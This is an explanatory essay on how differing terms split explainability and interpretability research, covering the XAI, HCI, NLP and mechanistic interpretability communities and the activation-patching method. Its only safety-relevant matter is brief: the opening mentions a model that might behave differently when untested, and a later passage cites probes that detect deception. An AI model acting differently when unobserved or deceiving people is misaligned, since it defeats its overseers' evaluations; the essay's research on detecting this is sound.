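# How differing terminology shaped explainability and interpretability research

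## The terms and the research communities that use them

Explainability and interpretability research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems arrive at their outputs and how to make this clear to people. It is needed because engineers who train a neural network choose the data and the training procedure but do not write the rules the network follows. Training produces millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, and nobody can simply read the rules off them. A doctor may want to know whether to rely on a network's diagnosis, a bank customer why she did not get a loan, and a safety researcher whether a model would behave differently when nobody is testing it.

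Several research communities took up the problem at different times and never agreed on a name for it. Some write "explainability", others "interpretability", "intelligibility" or "transparency", and European law requires "meaningful information". The field, in the broad sense, includes all of this work. Its research groups use several words for the same thing and also give single words several meanings, which is called terminological fragmentation. It is unclear whether the differing terms themselves did any harm, because groups with different vocabularies usually also have different journals, funders and goals. The terms may only reflect divisions that already existed.

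### The parts of a network

A neural network computes in stages called *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using its parameters and passes the results on. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of ResNet, an image classifier that has about 50 million parameters in about 100 layers and performs some ten billion arithmetic operations to label one picture. A network's *activations* at an internal point are the numbers it computes there while processing an input. Parameters stay fixed once training ends, whereas activations change with every input.

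A *gradient* measures how sensitive a model's output is to each part of its input. If f(x) is the output for an input made of the numbers x₁ to xₙ, the gradient is the list of derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, each of which gives the rate at which the output changes when only xᵢ changes slightly. In a linear model, f(x) = a₀ + k₁x₁ + … + kₙxₙ, the gradient is the list of coefficients k₁ to kₙ and is the same for every input, whereas in a neural network it varies from input to input. Researchers often turn the gradient into a saliency map, a picture or list showing which parts of an input most affected the output. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) warned that such a map holds only locally, so moving one pixel may produce a very different map.

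An *attention head* is a component of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. For each word, the head assigns weights to words in the text, combines information from them in those proportions, and passes on the result. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Heads working together locate an earlier "A" and put weight on the letter that came after it.

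### Who works on this

Machine-learning researchers and statisticians built models simple enough to read long before the subject had a popular name. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, dates the work to the early 1990s or earlier and notes that many of its papers have neither "interpretable" nor "explainable" in the title. Researchers in this line mostly say "interpretability", and they publish at general machine-learning conferences and in the journals of the fields where they apply their models.

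Human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use and understand computer systems, has an older term, *intelligibility*. In *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), Bellotti and Edwards argued that systems that sense their surroundings and act on what they infer must let users see what they have sensed or inferred, on what basis, and how they are acting on it. In their thermostat example, a householder who can see the target temperature and feels that the room is far hotter can work out that the air conditioner is faulty. If the setting is hidden, the same equipment is much harder to operate, even when it works perfectly. HCI researchers have their own conferences and journals, and many now use the term "explainability" too.

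The explainable AI (XAI) community owes its name to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The phrase goes back to 2004, according to the survey *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025), but it spread with a programme that DARPA launched in May 2017. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, report that the agency deliberately chose "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent", because it wanted systems that people could understand through explanations and the team wanted to draw on the psychology of explanation. The explanations were intended for end users, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to act on a recommendation. XAI researchers meet at workshops attached to machine-learning, general AI and HCI conferences.

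Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) began publishing focused studies of linguistic structure in neural networks around 2016. They call this work "interpretability" or "analysis" and write largely for one another. NLP's main conferences belong to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Saphra and Wiegreffe date the community's workshop, BlackboxNLP, to 2018 and its track at the main ACL conference to 2020.

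*Mechanistic interpretability*, in the narrow technical sense, means finding the causal steps inside a network that produce its output. Chris Olah coined the term for work on image classifiers that he and other OpenAI researchers began publishing online in 2020. The term later also became the name of a community, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four meanings in all. Many of the community's members came from outside machine learning and worried that advanced AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers.

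Lawyers write for the courts and for people affected by decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2016/679) requires organisations that make certain decisions automatically to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase that is not a term from any of the technical communities.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to assess an applicant and turns her down. The network uses four inputs that Lipton lists for real credit scores: the average age of her accounts, her debt ratio, her late payments and the number of her accounts in good standing. She asks the bank to explain the decision, and the bank passes her request to four specialists.

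The XAI researcher leaves the network unchanged and produces a post-hoc explanation, meaning one made for an already trained model. A common choice is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. The researcher makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the network and fits a small linear model to the results. The explanation consists of this model's coefficients, which might show that, for applications close to this one, the applicant's debt ratio counted against her twice as heavily as her late payments.

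An HCI researcher first asks whether an applicant who was refused credit wants to contest the decision or apply again in six months. The explanation might then be a screen on which the applicant can lower her debt ratio and watch the prediction change. The screen succeeds only if applicants who use it understand the system better or do better at what they were trying to do.

A mechanistic interpretability researcher would study the network's internals. One method is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run and measures the change in output. The researcher could copy activations from an accepted application into the refused one, a layer at a time, and see where the refusal becomes an acceptance. That would support a claim about which parts of the network carry the decisive information, but it would be of little use to the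 applicant. An NLP interpretability researcher might run much the same experiment if the bank used a language model to read her covering letter.

The lawyer asks what explanation the bank owes her, a question the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed in a similar case in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to CDBF's legal commentary on the judgment, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, Dun & Bradstreet need not hand over its algorithm but must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied.

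All four answers could be correct, but none could replace the others. Even if the specialists agreed on definitions, they would still do four different jobs because they have different people to satisfy.

### Attempts to fix the words

Lipton noticed that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition or the term was ill-defined, and his reading of the literature suggested that it was ill-defined. He divided the subject into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which covers what else can be learned from a trained model, for instance from pictures, verbal explanations or similar past cases.

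Lipton distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, for example, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution. People often call linear models more interpretable than neural networks, which is true of algorithmic transparency, but a linear model with thousands of heavily engineered inputs may be neither simulatable nor decomposable. Lipton therefore asked authors to state which sense they meant whenever they called a model interpretable.

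Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, focused more on how to test interpretability than on how to define it. They defined it as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms" to a person, which makes explaining part of interpretability and so cannot separate the two. Their lasting contribution was a classification of evidence by type of evaluation. In an *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help. In a *human-grounded* evaluation, people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. A *functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and instead uses a measurable stand-in, such as the number of inputs a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this last type most appropriate once experiments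 with people had validated the type of model in question. Researchers can use it without that validation, however, and two papers can both report "better interpretability" based on tests that have nothing in common.

Rudin distinguished sharply between interpretable models and explanations. In her usage, an *interpretable* model has a constrained form, such as a short list of rules, that lets people see how it works. An *explanation*, in the usage she found most common, is a second model that imitates a black box. She objected that a good imitation can still misdescribe the original. For example, a model might predict reoffending from age and criminal history and not use race. Because both inputs correlate with race, a second model could match most of its predictions with a rule based on race, and a judge would then read that the system had flagged a defendant for being black. Rudin proposed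 calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead.

DARPA and Rudin classify interpretable models differently. DARPA counted them as one of its three strategies for explainable AI, while Rudin contrasted them with explained black boxes. Shared terms could not resolve a second disagreement, which is about substance. Gunning and Aha saw an inherent tension between a model's performance and its explainability, but Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, especially for structured data with meaningful inputs.

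Rudin's terminology did not become standard. Gilpin and colleagues treat every explainable model as interpretable, but not every interpretable model as explainable. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to scientific knowledge. They write that, as a result, models that are explainable but not interpretable do not in general exist. In Rudin's usage, every black box with an explanation attached is such a model.

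Many authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe the difference but say they will use the words "loosely and interchangeably", as others do. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* does the same. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature: interpretability comes first, explainability comes first, or the words are synonyms. In interviews reported in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants treated them as synonyms.

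It is reasonable for survey authors to use the terms loosely. A survey has to cover papers that use them in different ways, and a strict definition would either exclude many of those papers or relabel them against their authors' wishes. But loose usage makes the literature harder for readers to follow. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by researchers in that older line of work, complains that papers titled "explainability" are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, and admits that even its own authors struggle to follow the literature. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) adds that loose terms persist because vagueness helps defenders of XAI evade criticism, though this accusation about their motives is hard to test.

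### Three different problems

People who complain about the terminology often have different problems in mind.

Researchers use "intelligibility" in different senses. For Bellotti and Edwards, it is something a system offers its user while running. Lipton found machine-learning authors using it for models whose individual parts make sense, whether or not a user ever sees those parts. The danger is that two people endorse the same sentence but mean different things by it. Medicine has had the same problem with "validation". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) cites an expert panel which found that the term meant substantially different things to regulators, laboratories, businesses and AI developers, with documented consequences for bringing tools into clinical use.

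The same method can also be classified under several terms. LIME appears under "model induction" in DARPA's scheme, "linear proxy models" in Gilpin and colleagues' survey, "local explanations" in Lipton's essay, and "post-hoc attribution" in Zhong's. Each label is sensible, but a student who searches for only one will miss papers filed under the other three.

Groups may also not read each other's work, even when their terms cause no confusion. The NLP and mechanistic communities both said "interpretability" and came to study the same kind of language model. Yet the NLP community was at first mostly unaware of the mechanistic work, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts, and its members later accused the newcomers of rediscovering old methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar divide between language and vision researchers, who asked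 related questions, sometimes with similar techniques, but whose work was often treated as separate lines of research. Clearer definitions would have done little to help in these cases. The physicists, by contrast, give "explainability" a meaning of their own and still cite the computer scientists.

### What would count as harm, and what else could have caused it

Fragmentation does harm if it makes research slower or worse. The obvious form is duplicated work, where a group spends months building a method that is no better than one another group has already published. Incompatible tests are harder to spot. Two groups test the same claim with measures that nobody can compare, so a failure in one literature never counts as evidence in the other. Researchers can also miss results, so that later users of a method keep making a mistake after someone has shown that the method fails or how to fix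 it.

Repeated work can be useful because a second group that reaches a finding without knowing of the first group's work has in effect replicated it, possibly with better tools. Separation can also protect an idea that the established group would have persuaded people to drop, and it can bring in people and money. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are critical of the split between the NLP and mechanistic communities, credit the newcomers with the field's new popularity. But a gain counts as a benefit of separation only if a single, well-connected field would probably not have made it.

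Even where the harm is clear, differing terminology may not have caused it. Different aims could explain much of it, since a team that serves intelligence analysts has little reason to read about attention heads. Researchers also publish in different venues. Someone who follows ACL conferences will not come across a finding posted only on a forum, and Saphra and Wiegreffe mention that ACL's former policy on preprints discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting there. Funders, too, had different ideas of what the research was for. DARPA paid for much early XAI work, while charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, have put millions into mechanistic interpretability.

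The last rival cause is the field's rapid growth. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) links the overloaded vocabulary to the large number of groups working in the field. In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim found more than 20,000 publications on interpretability in machine learning from the preceding five years. A newcomer reading one a day would have needed over fifty years to finish them, whatever terms they used.

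## How "mechanistic interpretability" came to name a community

NLP researchers and the mechanistic newcomers both called their work "interpretability", so "mechanistic" should describe how the newcomers' research differed, but many people could not tell how it did. In 2024 the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas wrote on Twitter that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network". Saphra and Wiegreffe cite his remark, largely agree with it, and trace how the distinction arose. They know this history well but are not neutral, since both had published NLP interpretability research by 2019, before the mechanistic community took up language models.

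### Four meanings

Under the *narrow technical* meaning, a study must identify causal steps inside the network, though these may explain only part of how an input becomes an output. Catherine Olsson and colleagues' 2022 work on induction heads, the attention heads behind the "ABABA" example, qualifies. CheckList, a set of tests for language models published by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues in 2020, does not qualify because it only compares inputs with outputs. Nor does a study that only finds a correlation, such as a neuron that is usually active when the text is about sport.

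Some specialists in causal methods want a stricter definition, under which a study must trace the complete path from input to output. This would not settle every case, because researchers disagree about whether induction heads would qualify. Saphra and Wiegreffe think they would not, because one would also have to explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern and how it gets from the earlier "B" to its prediction. But in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022), Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher now at Google DeepMind, lists induction heads as an example of an end-to-end explanation.

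The *broad technical* meaning covers any research that describes a model's internals, including work with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning's 2019 probe for the grammatical structure of sentences would count even without evidence that the model uses that structure. CheckList would still not count, because it tests only a model's behavior.

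In the *narrow cultural* meaning, the term covers any work the mechanistic community produces. Anthropic's 2023 report on sparse autoencoders qualifies because of who wrote it, regardless of its methods. Atticus Geiger and colleagues' 2020 paper is a good example of the narrow technical meaning, since it was one of the first two to apply activation patching to neural networks. But it falls outside the narrow cultural meaning because it appeared at BlackboxNLP before the mechanistic community had turned to language.

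The *broad cultural* meaning covers all interpretability research, especially on language models. It would include Wiegreffe's 2022 paper with Kaige Xie and Mark Riedl, which tests a question-answering system without examining its internals, but not the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, whose purpose was to build a model rather than explain one.

### From image classifiers to language models

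When NLP researchers began this work around 2016, they mostly studied recurrent networks, which transformers later replaced. Many struggled to find an audience until 2018, when BlackboxNLP immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. By the time ACL created its interpretability track in 2020, they had studied word vectors, attention, single neurons and probes, and had sometimes checked their findings by intervening on the model. They had also argued about whether a correlation is enough and whether anyone can understand a large model one neuron at a time. Saphra and Wiegreffe see the mechanistic community repeating both arguments.

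Most machine-learning researchers paid little attention to work in natural language processing (NLP). Saphra looked at the papers accepted in 2020 by ICML, a major machine-learning conference. More than three times as many cited work from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, as cited work from any ACL conference on NLP. In computer vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, and several papers had cast doubt on their reliability.

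Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distance his work from saliency maps. He studied *circuits*, groups of connected components that together carry out a recognisable computation. In 2024 he recalled that, shortly before he left Google Brain, a senior colleague had told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Saliency maps had put the colleague off the whole subject, and Olah wanted a name that would make such sceptics reconsider.

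Several of the researchers who had worked on circuits with Chris Olah at OpenAI then moved to Anthropic and began studying language models in 2021. Their first report there compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code, and people kept using the comparison. It describes the goal of the research but doesn't specify the methods. Because reverse engineering a network requires looking inside it, people soon applied the term "mechanistic interpretability" to the work of anyone who studied a network's internals.

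The term had marked a real difference in method in computer vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in language, the newcomers' goals and methods directly continued existing NLP research. Not every result was a continuation, though. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that earlier NLP studies had described attention heads one at a time, whereas the induction-head work explained how pairs of heads interact, and that NLP researchers found this exciting.

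The two groups had little contact. From 2021, MATS, a training programme in AI safety, became a common way for newcomers to enter the field. They used forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and met at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the wider AI safety community opposed publishing because they thought a better understanding of models would help people build dangerous ones. The newcomers may also have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest, when many of those researchers did not know about the forums.

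### The complaints of 2023

The disputes became public once mechanistic researchers began publishing at academic conferences. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called a new paper on controlling language models through their activations "important work", but complained that it ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many claims in another piece had already been published, except for those about autoencoders, which he suspected were unnecessary, and that this was "not atypical". Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

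Other critics gave the newcomers more credit or saw other causes. Yoav Artzi cited a 2014 precedent for one finding but thought current models probably did it much better. Michael Saxon accused a group of language-model researchers of not engaging with ACL papers, but in the same post also blamed policies that made it harder for junior NLP researchers to share and publicise their work early. An anonymous critic told Anthropic to learn from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, which suggests the newcomers had also missed work outside NLP.

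These tweets show that NLP researchers were frustrated and that several were thinking of specific earlier work. They do not show how common reinvention was, because Saphra and Wiegreffe chose which posts to quote, and people had little reason to tweet about a mechanistic paper that cited its predecessors properly.

People on both sides tried to improve matters. Belinkov invited mechanistic researchers to submit to NLP venues, and BlackboxNLP held a panel with them in December 2023. Nanda reworked one of his projects for peer review, adapting it to academic interests and language. But he conceded at the panel that such efforts had focused on general machine-learning conferences rather than specialist NLP ones.

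Saphra and Wiegreffe regard the many meanings of "mechanistic" as a product of the split, and a different name would probably not have prevented it. But the label may have prolonged the split. Popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often start their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, so students who learn from them may never find out that earlier work exists.

### Why NLP researchers adopted the label

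By 2024 many NLP researchers called their own work mechanistic, including the kind of work they had done for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to incentives such as the grants from effective altruist charities, new workshops, and student societies at elite universities that discussed mechanistic interpretability over free meals. Professors who wanted to recruit PhD students also had good reason to use the term. When Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked people who had not yet started a PhD which research area excited them most, the overwhelming answer was mechanistic interpretability.

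This explanation is plausible, but the evidence shows only that the label brought rewards, not that researchers adopted it for that reason. Some may have thought the label was accurate. In its narrow technical sense, it fit a researcher who had been intervening on activations since 2018 better than it fit many members of the mechanistic community.

Deciding which methods counted as mechanistic proved difficult. The best-known example is Nanda's glossary. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues, but classed ROME, the method that paper introduced, as non-mechanistic. The glossary is more consistent than this suggests, because editing a model is different from explaining it, even when one paper does both. Nanda describes ROME as a technique for editing a fact stored in a model, for example so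 that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

His treatment of probing is harder to defend. He lists it among the non-mechanistic techniques, but his own account of mechanistic interpretability relies on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions, and linear probing means looking for such directions in a model's activations. He later changed his practice, though not necessarily his definition, and called himself "a big convert to probes" in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

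Gradient methods also returned. The 2022 glossary lists saliency maps as non-mechanistic, but in 2023 Nanda promoted a faster, gradient-based version of activation patching. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the community has abandoned the distinction Olah coined the term to make. Their conclusion is slightly too strong, because the new methods use gradients to score components inside the model, whereas saliency maps score parts of the input.

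### The case for a separate paradigm

Nanda's glossary opens with a technical definition of mechanistic interpretability, although Saphra and Wiegreffe say he avoided a strict one and wrote instead that the field "feels distinct". He defines it as reverse engineering a network from its learned weights to algorithms that people can understand. The "feels distinct" remark comes later, in a section on neighbouring fields that he tells readers to take with a pinch of salt because he is biased. He says there that mechanistic researchers more often take one model and one task and try to understand them fully. He also thinks that researchers in explainable AI may care more about whether an explanation helps a user than about whether it is true to the model's computation. Comparing papers could test both generalisations.

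*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) treats the mechanistic approach as a separate paradigm, distinguished by its roots in AI safety and its ambition to reverse engineer whole networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* observes that most mechanistic research so far tackles only fragments of that goal, such as finding where a model stores one concept. An NLP researcher without that ambition could have done the same experiment, so the ambition does little to distinguish individual studies as mechanistic.

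In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) describe most explainable AI as "divide-and-conquer", meaning that researchers develop many methods, identify the situations in which people need explanations, and match methods to situations. A rejected loan applicant can learn what to change this way, but the separate explanations do not together show how the system works. Kästner and Crook want researchers to study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by breaking it into functional parts, locating them and experimenting on them in a coordinated way.

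Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. If somebody sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. A saliency map could highlight the label but could not explain why the model relied on it. Researchers who studied the network's internals found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict. Kästner and Crook admit that such investigations may take far more time and labour.

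The example supports Olah's original contrast with saliency maps. It is much weaker evidence that mechanistic research differs from NLP interpretability, because NLP researchers were also looking for the functions of neurons and attention heads. Kästner and Crook themselves cite Geiger's work as an academic exception to the neglect of their approach. There is a good argument that mechanistic interpretability is a different strategy from much of explainable AI, but a weaker one that it differs from what NLP researchers already did.

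Another problem is that Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers by social group, so they can hardly use the result to prove that the label tracks social group. They counted a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors had entered the field through the mechanistic or AI safety community, and as NLP if its lead authors had close ties to the ACL interpretability community. They judged this from what they knew of the authors' networks and backgrounds, and acknowledge that some of the authors would not use the labels this way. Their stronger evidence is that similar experiments appear in both groups. They also discussed their paper with Olah, Nanda and Belinkov, among others, which makes serious factual errors less likely.

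Even critics of the split agree that the newcomers brought energy. Introducing the Nanda interview, podcast host Wiblin describes growth from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe also note that the two groups' interests still differ, with mechanistic researchers paying particular attention to circuits and to how abilities develop during training, while NLP researchers draw more on linguistics and the mathematical theory of abstract machines.

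### The label in 2025 and 2026

Some authors have tried to restore a technical meaning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that people use the term inconsistently, chooses a technical sense, and describes mechanistic interpretability as one of three threads within interpretability research. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand, but places it within explainable AI.

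*Unboxing the Black Box* also reports that academia has not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic", which seems to conflict with Saphra and Wiegreffe's section title "We are all mechanistic now". Its search of Web of Science, a database of academic publications, found 23 items for "mechanistic interpretability" in 2024, up from 3 in 2022, against 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence". But the search excludes the blogs and forums where much of the work appeared, as well as relevant papers that never use the phrase. Saphra and Wiegreffe were also writing about language-model researchers, who use the term far more than academics as a whole.

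The definition used at the community's own workshops has become broader. In 2024, the organisers of the first ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability defined the subject as "reverse engineering the algorithms implemented by neural networks into human-understandable mechanisms". Two years later, after a NeurIPS 2025 workshop attended by more than 600 people, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno called it "the study of how neural networks function" in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the ICML 2026 event. The call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, invited work on all aspects of the subject, including applications, evaluations and theory. Posters at the workshop, held in Seoul that July, included work with linear probes that made no claim about mechanisms, which fits the broad technical meaning but not the narrow one.

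Similar research also appears under other names. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 include a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, the method Anthropic had made popular among mechanistic researchers. In the same year, ICML hosted a workshop on "actionable interpretability", where Stefan Heimersheim and two colleagues presented a paper on probes that detect deception. Heimersheim also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, but someone searching only for papers labelled "mechanistic" could easily miss his work on probes.

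The organisers of the 2026 workshop planned its programme around a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches. Pragmatic researchers use whatever information from inside a model helps with a practical problem, while ambitious ones still hope to reverse engineer the model's computation. The term "mechanistic interpretability" alone no longer identifies work in Olah's original sense, which some researchers now call "ambitious mech interp".

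## Measuring what an input or a model part contributes

Many mechanistic researchers rely on an experiment that has at least four names: causal mediation analysis, interchange intervention, causal tracing and activation patching. All four refer to the kind of swap that the mechanistic researcher tried on the refused loan. The resulting change in output gives an *attribution*, a score for how much the swapped part of the model contributed. Researchers also compute attributions for input features and training examples, often with similar mathematics but under other names.

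### Four names for one experiment

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took the term "mediation analysis" from causal inference, the study of the effects of interventions, such as giving a patient a drug. The drug may act on the illness directly. It may also cause headaches, and the aspirin the patient takes for them may affect the illness too. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron or an attention head like the aspirin, as a *mediator* between a model's input and its output.

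They tested for gender bias in GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find how much of this rise passes through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the neuron's *indirect effect*. For the *direct effect*, they changed the prompt to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse". In a related test on pronouns, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads in a small version of GPT-2 had as much effect as intervening on all 144.

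In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model from Google, had learned a particular algorithm for judging entailment. "Dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance". A short program can solve such problems by storing the relation between the two words and reversing it if the sentence contains "not". If BERT stores the relation at some internal location, copying the activation there from one example into another should change BERT's answer exactly when the same swap would change the program's answer. Geiger and colleagues called this an *interchange intervention* and carried out about seven million of them at one location, one for every pair of examples. BERT behaved like the program within several groups of examples, the largest containing 98 of the 2,678.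 They concluded that BERT had at least partly learned the algorithm.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) searched for where a larger GPT-2 recalls facts, and called their method *causal tracing*. They took sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, and then restored one internal state at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

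The origin of the term "activation patching" is less clear. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda recalls that he first knew the technique as "causal tracing" and is not sure where either name came from.

Four groups used different names for nearly the same operation, but at least in these papers, they did not invent it unaware of each other's work. Geiger and colleagues cite the work on gender bias. Meng and colleagues present their method as a case of causal mediation analysis and credit Vig's paper. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both papers. Nanda names Vig's paper as the earliest example he had seen.

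The different names have nonetheless lasted. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) adds a fifth, "representation denoising". *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory behind interchange interventions, proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but notes that some authors also use "activation patching" for setting activations to zero or transforming them in other ways. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) still describes interchange interventions and mediation analysis as two strands of research, and places activation patching and causal tracing under mediation analysis.

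### Three runs and a fraction

The most common form of the experiment runs the model three times. In the *clean run*, the researcher enters an ordinary prompt and saves the activations. In the *corrupted run*, she alters the prompt so that the model loses the information she is studying. In the *patched run*, she repeats the corrupted run but replaces one activation with its saved value from the clean run. If the correct answer returns, that activation was enough to supply the information the corruption removed.

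Researchers usually report the share of the lost performance that the patch restores:

share restored = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

Suppose the score measures how strongly a model prefers "Seattle" to a wrong city. It is 3.0 in the clean run, falls to 0.5 when noise obscures "Space Needle", and rises to 2.0 when the researcher restores one layer's activation. The share restored is (2.0 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.6. A share of 0 means that restoring the activation had no effect on the score, and a share of 1 means that it returned the score to its clean value. A negative share means that it lowered the score further.

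Zhang and Nanda use this formula for activation patching, while *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) multiplies it by 100 and calls the procedure causal tracing. Vig and colleagues write their effects as a proportional change from the unaltered prompt, but this difference is also mostly notation. With the same three scores, their indirect effect would be 2.0/0.5 − 1 = 3 and their total effect 3.0/0.5 − 1 = 5, and dividing the first by the second again gives 0.6. The two versions always agree on a single prompt, but their averages over many prompts can differ.

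Causal tracing ranks a model's parts by how much each restores the original output. Geiger and colleagues used the same kind of swap, called an interchange intervention, to test a hypothesis about the model's algorithm. They checked whether each swap produced the output the algorithm predicts, including the many cases in which the output should not change. A location could score highly in causal tracing but fail this test.

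### Choices that change the result

How researchers corrupt the prompt matters far more than what they call the method. Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". When they repeated the factual-recall experiment on GPT-2, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as replacement did, and the clear peak around layer 16 hardly appeared with replacement. They do not call the noise results illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement gave the sharper peak.

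They suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Their evidence comes from sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the model should answer "Mary". On clean prompts, a group of attention heads that copy names put an average weight of 0.58 on the correct name. After replacement, these heads worked as before but attended to the other name. After noise, they split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Noise had evidently disrupted how the heads work as well as removing the information, so restoring an earlier component repaired less of the behaviour.

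The choice of score also matters, because measuring probability can hide heads that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, corruption had already cut the probability of the right name to 0.03. Probability can't fall below zero, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and a head known to hurt performance did not stand out from the rest. Zhang and Nanda recommend the *logit difference*, which compares the raw scores a model gives to the right and wrong answers before turning them into probabilities. This difference can keep falling even when the probability is near zero, and they found the head by using it.

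Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to see what breaks the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a toy circuit to show that the two directions can give different results. If an output needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone in the corrupted run doesn't recover the output, but corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring A recovers the output, but corrupting A does no harm because B still produces it. Language models contain such backups, so a researcher who patches in only one direction may overlook an important component.

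Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the name "causal tracing" because people use it both for the noise method and for any patch from a clean run into a corrupted one. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) uses it in the narrow sense, while Nanda had earlier treated it as roughly interchangeable with activation patching. Two "causal tracing" results could therefore differ severalfold because of the corruption alone. Agreeing on one name would not solve this, because the lack of a standard procedure was a bigger problem than the lack of a standard term. Zhang and Nanda found that papers tended to choose their own corruption and their own score, and these choices can differ even between papers that both use the name "activation patching".

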